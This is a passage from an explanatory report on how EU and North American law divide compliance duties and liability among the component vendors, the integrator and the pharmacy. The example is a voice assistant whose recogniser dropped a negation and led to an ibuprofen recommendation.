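Meta and Google license Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 on more restrictive terms. Meta's policy prohibits the unlicensed practice of medicine, among other uses, and requires developers to tell users about known dangers of their systems. Llama is free, but its licence requires licensees to indemnify Meta against third parties' claims. If D built the pharmacy's assistant on Llama, it would take on this liability even though Meta had promised it nothing about the model.

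Enforcing these restrictions is difficult once somebody has copied the weights. Meta could end D's licence and sue, but first it would have to discover the breach, and a copy on D's own computers sends no conversations to Meta. Google reserved the right in its Gemma terms to restrict use remotely. It can do that for a service it runs, but not for a copy on somebody else's computer. Removing a model from a download site prevents new downloads from that site but doesn't affect existing copies.

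The legal basis for a lawsuit is also uncertain. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. That case concerned human-written software, whereas training produces a model's weights automatically, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects them. If it doesn't, the licensor must rely mainly on contract law, which is much weaker against someone who got a copy from a third party and never agreed to the licence.

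If D rents a hosted copy of an open model, the host is another supplier with its own terms. The host can suspend D's account even if the model's developer can't, though D could move the same weights to another host.

If component A were a copy of Whisper that D ran itself, D would have no recognition vendor to share the $300,000 loss. It would have paid no fees, received no warranty and accepted a licence that excludes liability. In return, D could keep the same tested version for as long as it liked, use the model's internal signals to look for invented text, and avoid sending callers' voices to a separate recognition company. D would also take over the vendor's work, including finding and fixing errors that a commercial supplier might have corrected.

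## Who must comply under the EU AI Act

Contracts can move the cost of the pharmacy call from one company to another, but they generally can't cancel the duties that the EU AI Act assigns to companies by role. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also covers companies outside the EU that market AI systems there. The most demanding duties apply only to systems in the Act's "high-risk" category, which covers uses that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), revised several of these rules in July 2026.

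### The role of each company

| Party | Role | Main duties for any assistant | Extra duties if the assistant is high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's vendor, recogniser | Component supplier | None towards D | A written agreement with D on information and help |
| B's vendor, language model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Documents for D and for regulators, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data | The same written agreement |
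| C's vendor, synthesiser | Component supplier | Marking its audio, if it sells a finished speech service | The same written agreement |
| D, integrator | Provider of the assistant | Telling callers that they are dealing with AI, marking output | Risk management, testing, technical documents, a conformity assessment before sale, monitoring afterwards |
| Pharmacy | Deployer | Disclosing deepfakes | Following D's instructions, assigning trained people to oversee the assistant, monitoring it |

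A company can have different roles for different products. A's vendor is the provider of the transcription service it sells under its own name, but it supplies only a component of the pharmacy's assistant. D is the provider of the whole assistant even if it trained none of the models.

If the assistant is not high-risk, the last column doesn't apply. D and the pharmacy must still take measures to improve their staff's understanding of AI, although the 2026 amendments no longer require them to ensure a sufficient level. General product surveillance rules apply too. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) points out that the provider of any AI system must inform the authorities if it has reason to believe the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. D would therefore have to act if it learned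 that its assistant was recommending medicines that callers had said they couldn't take. But the Act doesn't require component A's vendor to tell D how often the component misses a negation.

### What the language model's vendor must document

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. Under Article 53, its provider must give documents to any company that intends to build a system on it, whether or not the system is high-risk. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

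The documents must give D a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. At a minimum, they must describe:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it suits
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date, the architecture and the number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means of integrating the model
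- the type and origin of the training data, where applicable

This list doesn't include the rate of mistaken or harmful answers. D might learn from the documents that B accepts only text of a certain length, but not how often B asks a caller to confirm a doubtful remark.

A voluntary code of practice fills in some of the details. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, its transparency chapter is meant to ensure that the AI Office (the European Commission's AI regulator) and companies that build on a model get essential information. Signatories agree to answer those companies' requests for further necessary information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.

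Speech recognisers and synthesisers usually fall outside Article 53. In its 2025 guidance, the Commission gave a model trained only to transcribe speech as an example of one too narrow to count as general-purpose. So for an ordinary assistant, the Act requires documents about B, which answered the transcript sensibly, but not about A, which left the word "can't" out of that transcript.

D would not normally take over B's duties by fine-tuning the model. Under the same guidance, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few integrators could afford that much computing power for a leading model.

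### When a voice assistant is high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws require an outside body to assess. Medical device software can qualify this way. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. For voice assistants, the most relevant entry covers emergency calls and the triage of emergency patients.

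The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples, and its web page *Essential Services* adds one about interviews for public benefits.

| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking emergency calls by urgency | Yes | The system evaluates and classifies calls |
| Listening to an emergency call and alerting the human call-taker to signs of danger | Yes | It helps classify the call, even though a person decides |
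| Assessing the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service | Yes | It performs a first triage |
| Transcribing emergency calls and picking out keywords | No | It doesn't evaluate the call |
| Booking medical appointments | No | The task doesn't concern life-threatening emergencies |
| Transcribing and summarising a benefits interview | Exempt if the case handler is present and can check the summary | The output supports the decision but doesn't determine it |

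The Commission took comments on the draft guidelines until 23 July 2026, and even the final version will not be binding. The examples still show that a small change can matter, since a tool that only transcribes emergency calls is outside the category until it also rates their urgency. Having a person make the final decision doesn't change the system's purpose, but it can help a provider show that the AI does only minor preparatory work and so qualifies for an exemption.

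Companies can't avoid the rules by splitting the work between several vendors. When several AI systems together influence a decision about a person, the European Commission treats the combination as a single system. Transcription alone may not be high-risk, but the recogniser in an emergency triage assistant produces the text on which the ranking depends. The whole assistant is therefore high-risk, and A's vendor is supplying a high-risk system.

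An assistant that gives opening hours, takes orders and books appointments is not high-risk, but adding an emergency feature could make it so. A call to a pharmacy is probably not an "emergency call", because the draft draws on telecoms law, where the term means contacting a recognised emergency centre. But the draft also classifies chatbots intended to trigger emergency medical services in medical institutions as high-risk. If D trained the assistant to recognise a caller in danger and summon an ambulance, a regulator might apply the same reasoning to a pharmacy. D could avoid the question by instead giving every caller an easy way to reach staff, but a confused or very ill caller might not use it.

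### When medical advice makes the assistant a medical device

The ibuprofen advice raises the possibility that the assistant is a medical device. EU law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating illness in individual people. Software that provides information for treatment decisions generally needs an assessment by an outside body. If D sold its assistant as a tool for recommending medicines to callers with symptoms, it would probably be a medical device that needs this assessment, which would make it high-risk under the AI Act. D would also have to comply with the medical device rules, which already apply.

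Much therefore depends on how D describes the product. D's instructions, sales material, other statements and technical documents define its intended purpose. If they present the system as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its purpose. A sentence in the terms of service excluding high-risk uses wouldn't help D if its sales video showed the assistant choosing a painkiller for a caller.

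If D had consistently described the assistant as only for orders and opening hours, the ibuprofen call would be outside its intended purpose. The assistant would probably not be high-risk, although the caller's injury would be just as serious. In that case D should also have prevented the assistant from answering medical questions, since a narrow description doesn't stop callers from asking them.

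Different rules apply to voice controls inside another product. Under the amended Act, AI used only for convenience or user assistance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A voice command that changes the dose on an insulin pump would be a safety component, but one that dims the screen normally would not.

### How another company can become the provider

D might not remain the provider of a high-risk assistant. The European Commission's web page *Article 25*, which contains the amended text, sets out three ways another company can take over the provider's duties.

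- **Rebranding:** a pharmacy chain puts its own name on D's high-risk assistant. The two companies can agree by contract to leave the duties with D.
- **Substantial modification:** the chain makes a major change that D's original assessment did not cover, such as installing a cheaper and less accurate recogniser, and the assistant remains high-risk.
- **Repurposing:** the chain turns an ordinary assistant into a high-risk one, for example by using it to triage emergency patients.

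If D lets the pharmacy edit the assistant's instructions, the pharmacy could repurpose the assistant by adding one paragraph. It would then need a risk management system, technical documents and a conformity assessment for software it didn't build. D should therefore restrict who can edit the instructions and warn its customers that changing them can create these obligations.

D would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to cooperate with the pharmacy. Under the 2026 amendments, this includes providing technical documents sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and targeted access for testing and validation. If D knew that its recogniser sometimes dropped negations, it would have to tell the pharmacy.

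D can avoid the duty to cooperate and hand over documents by clearly specifying in advance that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. A pharmacy that ignored the restriction would have all the provider's duties but no right under Article 25 to the information it needed to meet them. D therefore doesn't have to support uses it never agreed to, but the restriction doesn't protect callers if the pharmacy ignores it.

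### The written agreement with component suppliers

If D itself sells a high-risk assistant, Article 25(4) requires D and its suppliers to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that D needs to comply with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. The amended text names AI models alongside systems, tools, services, components and processes.

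Most vendors' standard terms would probably not be enough. With only a warning that transcripts may contain errors, D wouldn't know how accurate the recogniser is for the pharmacy's callers or when the vendor will replace it. AssemblyAI bans high-risk uses, so D would need a different recogniser or a negotiated exception.

Suppliers that make tools or components publicly available under a free and open-source licence don't need such an agreement, but this exception doesn't cover general-purpose AI models. If D used Whisper under its MIT licence, it would need no agreement with OpenAI about the recogniser. If D used Qwen3 8B under Apache 2.0, the exception probably wouldn't apply, because Qwen3 is a general-purpose model.

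Article 53 exempts the providers of most open-source general-purpose models from supplying the standard documents, yet Article 25(4) requires an agreement covering any such model used in a high-risk system. D may have downloaded the model without contacting its developer. The developer has little reason to sign an agreement, especially if it earns no money from D.

The 2026 amendments allow fines for breaking the duty to cooperate or the duty to make a written agreement. As under Article 50, the maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. If D had a turnover of €5 million, its maximum fine would be:

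0.03 × €5 million = €150,000

A vendor with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, which gives it a stronger reason to sign than D's bargaining power would.

The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, but there is no sign that it has. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) help public bodies buy AI systems. A public hospital could use them in its contract with D, but they were not written for D's contract with A's vendor. The Commission is preparing guidelines on responsibilities under Article 25, which could settle some of the open questions.

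### What suppliers can reasonably be asked to share

Schnurr argues that D may request only what it needs to meet a specific duty under the Act. The more a component affects the risks of the whole system, the more D may reasonably ask about it. Schnurr's suggestions could work as follows for a recogniser in a high-risk pharmacy assistant.

| Information | Example | How the vendor could share it |
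|---|---|---|
| Purpose and general operation | The recogniser is meant for adult speech in certain languages | Public documents for each version |
| Performance in different conditions | The rate of missed negations in phone calls from older people | Directly to D, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Changes | The date and known effects of an update | A notice to D without waiting for a request |
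| Incidents elsewhere | Another integrator's assistant also lost the word "not" | A prompt warning to D |
| Sensitive security weaknesses | A way to make the recogniser insert false words | To a regulator or a trusted third party |

The last channel lacks a clear legal basis, because Article 25(4) refers to help for the provider, not for a regulator. Using a trusted third party could work if arranged by contract, as long as D received its assurance.

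The second row contains the figure D most needs, but A's vendor might still refuse to provide it. Schnurr's minimum covers only information that D cannot reasonably obtain itself, and D could measure missed negations by playing test recordings through the assistant. Schnurr accepts that a provider can test the finished system independently, but adds that suppliers' results can help the provider find the causes of poor performance. D has a better case for advance notice of updates, since testing the current version can't show what the vendor will change later.

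Article 25(4) seems to depend on D being able to make an agreement with every supplier. If D buys a recogniser through an intermediary, it has no direct contract with the recogniser's vendor, who may not even know that a high-risk system uses it. D also has no contract with an outside website that the assistant connects to for a moment during a call. Even if the website is free to use, that doesn't make it open-source.

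Schnurr proposes passing information along the existing contracts instead. The recogniser's vendor would inform the intermediary, which would inform D. Only suppliers that had contracted directly with D about the high-risk system would have duties under Article 25(4). Suppliers could rule out high-risk uses in advance, but a supplier with such a contract couldn't rely on that exclusion if its conduct showed that it knew about the use and accepted it.

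This approach is practical and avoids imposing high-risk duties on every company that sells a general digital service. Schnurr warns that if the duties are too broad or uncertain, vendors may stop supplying high-risk fields such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good. But the proposal leaves a gap at the intermediary, because Article 25(4) barely covers what the intermediary's own suppliers owe. D would therefore depend on contracts it can't read. Schnurr recognises that contracts may fail when one side has much more power or information, or after a serious incident, and suggests that regulators may need to provide a fallback.

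CERRE received support or input for the series from several members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though the views are Schnurr's own. Microsoft sells speech recognition and hosts other companies' models, so it has a stake in how far suppliers' duties extend.

### Which authority supervises a mixed assistant

Who supervises the assistant also depends on who made its language model. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both. National authorities are the main supervisors of an assistant like D's, which uses another firm's model.

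| Assistant | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| OpenAI sells an assistant built on its own model | AI Office |
| D builds an assistant on B's model | National authorities |
| Either company sells an assistant that is a medical device | National authorities |
| Either assistant is part of a very large online platform designated under EU law | AI Office |

Further exceptions cover critical infrastructure, courts, law enforcement and some financial services. A deployer normally stays under national supervision even when the AI Office supervises the assistant it uses. The pharmacy would therefore answer to a national authority in either of the first two cases.

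Different authorities supervise different vendors in a mixed assistant. After the ibuprofen call, a national authority could investigate D and the pharmacy, but the AI Office supervises B's vendor as the provider of a general-purpose model. If the national authority needed that vendor's confidential model documents, it would have to ask the AI Office to request them. According to the code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), such a request may cover only what is strictly necessary, for example to assess a high-risk system whose provider did not make the model.

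D may also have to deal with authorities in several countries that interpret the rules differently, while a company selling an assistant built on its own model would usually have one supervisor for those rules. This gives the single-company product a small regulatory advantage unrelated to its safety. If B's vendor bought D, the AI Office would normally take over supervision of the assistant, even if the software stayed the same.

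### When the high-risk rules begin

The high-risk rules, including Article 25, will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under product safety law. The EU postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. An assistant that triages emergency patients could fall under either date, depending on whether it also counts as a medical device.

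Systems already on the market when the rules begin generally don't have to comply until their design changes significantly. If D lawfully launched a high-risk triage assistant in November 2027, it could keep selling the same model to new customers after the rules begin that December. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

It is unclear how this exemption would apply to a cascade. If A's vendor replaced its recogniser in 2028, D would not have changed its own software, but a regulator would still have to decide whether the assistant's design had changed significantly.

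## Who pays for harm under EU product liability law

Fines under the AI Act go to public authorities, so the caller needs liability law to get the hospital bill paid. The main EU rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, which replaces a directive from 1985. Each member state must pass national laws to put it into effect, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Suppose integrator D launches the pharmacy's assistant in 2027, in a country that has passed such a law.

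Under the directive, the caller has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove fault, so D can't avoid liability by showing that its engineers were careful. Anyone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation, even a caller who bought nothing from D and doesn't know of component A's vendor.

### Software as a product

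The 1985 directive did not make clear whether software was a product, but the new one expressly includes it. Under the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software counts whether it runs on a device, over a network or as a hosted service. The recitals also treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, so D is the manufacturer of the assistant.

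Information, however, is not a product. An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. D could argue that the ibuprofen recommendation was also information.

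That argument seems weaker for an assistant, because the newspaper printed a fixed text, while the assistant processed the caller's words and got them wrong. The recitals describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", which fits the ibuprofen call. D would probably still raise the argument, and courts have issued no judgments under the new rules that could settle it.

### Components reached over a network

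A component is any item, physical or not, that someone integrates into a product or connects to it. This includes a "related service", which is a digital service that the product needs to perform one or more of its functions. The assistant needs A to take in what callers say and the language model B to produce a reply. A court could therefore classify A as hosted software or as a related service, and A would be a component either way. Internet access is not a related service, but an assistant that becomes unsafe when its connection fails could itself be defective.

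D is liable for a defective component if its integration was within D's control. This covers components that D integrates itself and those that D authorises or consents to, including later updates from another company. D chose A's model and connected it, so the integration was within D's control even though D can't inspect or change the model.

Suppose A's vendor replaces its recogniser overnight and the new version drops words such as "not" more often. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after launch. That defence isn't available for software, updates or related services within the manufacturer's control, so D could be liable for a change it didn't know about. If the pharmacy connected its own drug database, D would not have consented to the connection merely by making it technically possible.

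Editing the assistant's instructions may also change who is liable. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer. But if D gave the pharmacy a screen for editing the instructions, D arguably authorised the change and remains liable. Under the AI Act, the same edit could make the pharmacy the provider instead of D.

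### Which part was defective?

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts look at what the public at large may expect, not what a particular caller expected. They consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presents the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it.

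| Part | Case for a defect | Case against | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser A | It reversed the meaning of a safety-critical remark | All recognisers make mistakes | Depends on how often it loses negations and how the vendor presents it |
| Language model B | It recommended a medicine without asking what the caller couldn't take | The transcript said that ibuprofen was fine | Probably not defective |
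| Synthesiser C | None | It spoke the text correctly | Not defective |
| D's complete assistant | It recommended the medicine the caller had just ruled out, without checking | People know that AI makes mistakes | Probably defective |

A recogniser that meets its stated error rate can still be defective, because the test concerns safety, not whether a product matches its specification. If A loses one negation in 1,000 on phone calls, and its vendor publishes that figure and tells customers to confirm critical remarks, a court would have little reason to call A defective. The court could decide differently if A loses one in 30 and its vendor advertises it for pharmacies, even if the average word error rate is the same. The existence of a better recogniser would not by itself prove a defect.

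The case against D is stronger. Suppose that 2 percent of the pharmacy's 1,000 daily callers mention a medicine they can't take, and A loses the negation in 1 percent of those remarks. Over a year, the number of reversed remarks is:

1,000 × 365 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 73

If reading remarks back catches about 86 percent of these errors, as in the earlier example, about 10 remain. The rates are invented, but D could foresee the problem and reduce it with an extra turn in the conversation. People who phone a pharmacy, many of them elderly or ill, can reasonably expect not to be offered a medicine they have just ruled out. An assistant that gives advice about medicines but never reads critical facts back is therefore probably defective. This doesn't apply to an assistant that only gives opening hours, because it has no such facts to confirm.

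A warning that the assistant may make mistakes would not protect D from liability, because under the recitals a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Describing the assistant as a tool for orders and opening hours might keep it out of the AI Act's high-risk category, but would help D less under product liability law, because people who phone a pharmacy predictably ask about medicines.

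The pharmacy could face a claim if the assistant is introduced as its own, even though it made none of the software, because a company that puts its name on a product and presents itself as the maker counts as a manufacturer. Otherwise the pharmacy is at most a distributor. A distributor becomes liable if the caller can't identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

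If A's vendor is outside the EU, the caller can also claim from A's importer or the vendor's authorised representative in the EU. These roles come from trade in physical goods, so it is unclear who counts as the importer of a recogniser that runs on American servers.

### The component maker's defence

If A was defective and made the assistant defective, the caller can claim from A's vendor as well as D. The vendor escapes liability if it proves that the assistant's defect is attributable to the assistant's design or to instructions from D.

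The vendor could argue that D knew recognisers lose words, received a low confidence score for "can", and let the assistant give advice anyway. This would be persuasive if the vendor had published A's rate of missed negations and told customers to confirm critical remarks, but much less so if it had not disclosed a high rate, since D can't design around an error it has no reason to expect. The defence would also help if D had asked the vendor for a faster setting that made more mistakes.

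This gives a vendor a reason to publish the kind of safety manual that car suppliers write. The manual would give D information that the AI Act doesn't generally entitle it to, and give the vendor evidence for its defence.

Another defence protects a company if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. D would struggle to use this defence, because researchers have already published cases of recognisers dropping negations. Countries may also restrict the defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

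### Getting evidence from several firms

The caller may start with only hospital records, a phone bill and their memory of the call. Once they have presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require a defendant to compile material and present it clearly, so D might have to produce a readable timeline of the call instead of raw log files.

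These orders apply only to parties in the lawsuit. The directive doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties, so a caller who sues only D would have to rely on national procedural rules to obtain A's internal records, which is a reason to sue A's vendor too.

The caller normally has to prove the defect and the causal link, but in some situations the court presumes them.

| Situation | What the court presumes | Example from the pharmacy |
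|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required | Defect | D has the recording but refuses to produce it |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | A high-risk assistant lacks the logging the AI Act requires, once that rule applies |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm | Defect | The recording shows the assistant recommending the medicine the caller had ruled out |
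| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link | A reaction to ibuprofen follows advice to take it |
| Proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Nobody can reconstruct why the assistant gave the advice |

A defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as their example of an obvious malfunction, so D might argue that a misheard word is too subtle to qualify.

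For complex AI, the most useful presumption is probably the one that applies when proof is excessively difficult. A caller who sues then only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. Reed Smith reports that proposals in Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". Courts may have to decide whether this wording conflicts with the directive's general ban on stricter or looser national rules.

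The presumptions help because no single firm has the full record. In a claim against D, the caller has to show that the complete assistant was defective, but not whether the fault lay in A, in B or in how D joined them. D could be liable even if every vendor proved that its part met its specification.

The presumptions are less helpful when nobody kept the evidence. A vendor that retains no data has nothing to disclose, so it probably doesn't trigger the first presumption. The caller has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the liable company. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product's launch, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Recordings kept for six months could be deleted long before the caller sues.

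If only the transcript survives, the remaining record of the call contradicts the caller. Published tests showing that A sometimes loses negations would help the caller, but if the error rate is low, they wouldn't make the caller's version likely. A medical record of the intolerance would help more, since someone who has avoided ibuprofen for years is unlikely to tell a pharmacy that they can take it.

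### What the caller can recover from a €300,000 loss

Suppose the caller's losses are €90,000 for medical care, €150,000 in lost income and €60,000 for pain and suffering. The directive requires compensation for all material losses that result from an injury, so the medical care and lost income are covered, for a total of €240,000. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. If the country allowed only €20,000 for it, the caller would receive €260,000 in all.

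The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination don't qualify on their own. A caller would therefore have no claim under the directive for losing a day's pay because the assistant misheard an order, or for being served badly because of their accent.

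The defendants' best argument for paying less may be that the caller knew they couldn't take ibuprofen and took it anyway. A court can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. The caller would answer that they had mentioned the problem and trusted the pharmacy's assistant to take it into account. If the court put 20 percent of the blame on the caller, the award would be:

0.80 × €300,000 = €240,000

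Someone else's carelessness doesn't reduce the award in this way. If the pharmacy's staff had ignored earlier complaints about the assistant, D would still owe the caller the full amount.

Suppose the court awards the whole €300,000. If A's vendor and D are both liable, they are jointly and severally liable, so the caller can collect the full sum from either one, but only once. No contract can limit or exclude this liability to the caller, and national law can't cap it.

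### How the firms divide the €300,000

A firm that has paid the caller can seek recourse, meaning reimbursement, from other firms liable for the same damage. National law determines each firm's share. The table shows possible results, assuming the caller collects from D unless D is insolvent.

| Situation | D finally pays | A's vendor finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| Only D's design was defective | €300,000 | €0 |
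| A's defect was entirely to blame, with no cap on recourse | €0 | €300,000 |
| The court divides the loss equally, with no cap | €150,000 | €150,000 |
| The court divides it equally, but a valid contract term caps D's recovery at €10,000 | €290,000 | €10,000 |
| A's vendor is a small firm and D has waived recourse | €300,000 | €0 |
| Both firms are liable, but D is insolvent and pays nothing | €0 | €300,000 |

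Joint liability makes the solvent firm bear the risk that the other can't pay. It doesn't protect the caller if D is the only liable firm and has no money or insurance. The directive allows countries to use or set up compensation schemes for such cases but doesn't require them to, and it doesn't require D to buy insurance.

Which firm pays first can also matter. If the caller collects €300,000 from A's vendor and the court divides the loss equally, the vendor can claim €150,000 from D. The €10,000 cap limits what D can recover from the vendor, so it might not reduce the €150,000 the vendor still bears. An indemnity in the contract might let the vendor claim more from D, if it is enforceable under national law.

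The special rule for small software suppliers lets D waive recourse completely. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The staff and finances of partner and linked companies count too, so a large group can't use a small subsidiary to qualify. The supplier must have been small when it placed the component on the market, and D must have agreed to the waiver by contract.

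The European Parliament and Council justify this rule by saying that it supports innovation and that the maker of the complete product is liable for defective components anyway. The waiver doesn't bind the caller, who could still collect the entire €300,000 from the small vendor.

Larger vendors might also want such a waiver, and the directive doesn't expressly forbid one. D could argue that a special rule for small firms would be pointless if every firm could get the same protection. A large vendor could answer that the ban on contracting out protects only the injured person and that national law otherwise governs recourse. The vendor's reading fits the text somewhat better, but national courts may disagree.

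D may find it harder to prove its case than the caller did. The directive's presumptions help people claiming compensation for damage but don't extend to recourse between firms. Under national law, D might have to prove that A itself was defective, so D needs its own record of the audio it sent and the transcript it received.

### Free and open-source components

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer group gave away the recogniser and D built it into the assistant, D, rather than the volunteers, would be liable to the caller for defects in the recogniser. D could not recover the €300,000 from anyone under the directive.

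A free download isn't automatically exempt, because a company can supply a product commercially without charging for it. Whisper's MIT licence gives users the freedoms that the recitals describe, but a court would still have to decide whether OpenAI released Whisper in the course of its business. Meta and Google would face the same question over Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. Their claim to the exemption would be weaker, because their licences restrict use, while the recitals describe open-source licences as allowing anyone to run and change the software.

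### Which assistants and countries the new rules cover

The directive originally applied to products launched after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covered those launched before that date. A product launched on 9 December would have fallen under neither. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), published on 7 May, closed the gap by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

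An assistant launched earlier stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. The recitals support this for updates that are substantial modifications, but not for routine fixes. Switching to a less accurate recogniser could qualify if it increased the risk in a way that D's original assessment hadn't foreseen. If D launched its hosted assistant in 2025 and signs up a new pharmacy in 2027, a court would have to decide whether the pharmacy is receiving a new product or further supply of the old one.

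EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the directive, and many were late. In late November, Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) listed Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia as finished, but not Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland, Romania or Slovenia. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, to apply from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). According to Reed Smith, Lithuania adopted its law in June. In August, the firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

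An EU directive generally can't impose duties on private companies without a national law implementing it. In a country that missed the deadline, the caller would have to rely on existing law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Bulgaria's draft law would apply retroactively to products launched after 8 December.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. The directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports.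 It formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025.

The withdrawal matters most for a claim against the pharmacy. A claim that the pharmacy carelessly put an untested assistant on its phone line depends on national law. The Product Liability Directive leaves such claims intact, but its rules on disclosure and presumptions don't apply to them. The caller may therefore find it easier to prove a case against D than against the pharmacy.

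## Who pays for harm in North American courts

The United States has no general federal law on defective products, so an American caller would rely mainly on state law. Under strict liability, a company that sells a defective product pays for the injuries it causes, even if the company was careful. Under negligence, the caller must prove that a company failed to take reasonable care. In Canada outside Quebec, a claim against a manufacturer the caller never dealt with generally requires proof of negligence.

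### The component-parts rule

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of US law called Restatements. These have no legal force of their own, but courts often adopt them. Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* makes the supplier of a component liable in two situations:

- The component is itself defective, and its defect causes the harm.
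- The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted this rule in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), a case about a microwave oven factory. Komatsu had supplied six metal presses, each with a light beam that stopped the line if anything crossed it. Another company, Orii, drew the layout to the factory's specifications. The layout put a robot in the path of the last press's beam, so the factory had to switch that beam off to run the line. When McArthur Davis reached in to remove scrap, a colleague restarted the line and the press crushed Davis's hand.

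Davis's own expert criticised the line, not the press by itself. A federal trial court had ruled for Komatsu, and the Tennessee judges confirmed that the supplier of a component free of defects is generally not liable for a dangerous product that someone else designs around it. They noted that every court they had found that had faced the question had adopted this doctrine. The pharmacy's assistant may be a similar case. If recogniser A counts as free of defects, the danger came from integrator D's decision to let the assistant give advice without checking that it had recognised the speech correctly.

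Under the Restatement's comments, a supplier can substantially participate by designing a component specifically for the finished product, helping change the product so that it accepts the component, or playing a large part in choosing which component to use. Building a part to the buyer's specifications isn't enough, nor is technical advice about the part by itself.

The rule protects suppliers mainly because they know little about their customers' products. Without it, a supplier whose recogniser served pharmacies, taxi firms and restaurants would have to hire experts in each field to check designs it had no part in. That would be expensive for a cheap part, and the customer is already responsible for making the product safe. The argument is weaker for a recogniser that a vendor advertises specifically for medical speech, because the vendor has already chosen to learn about that field.

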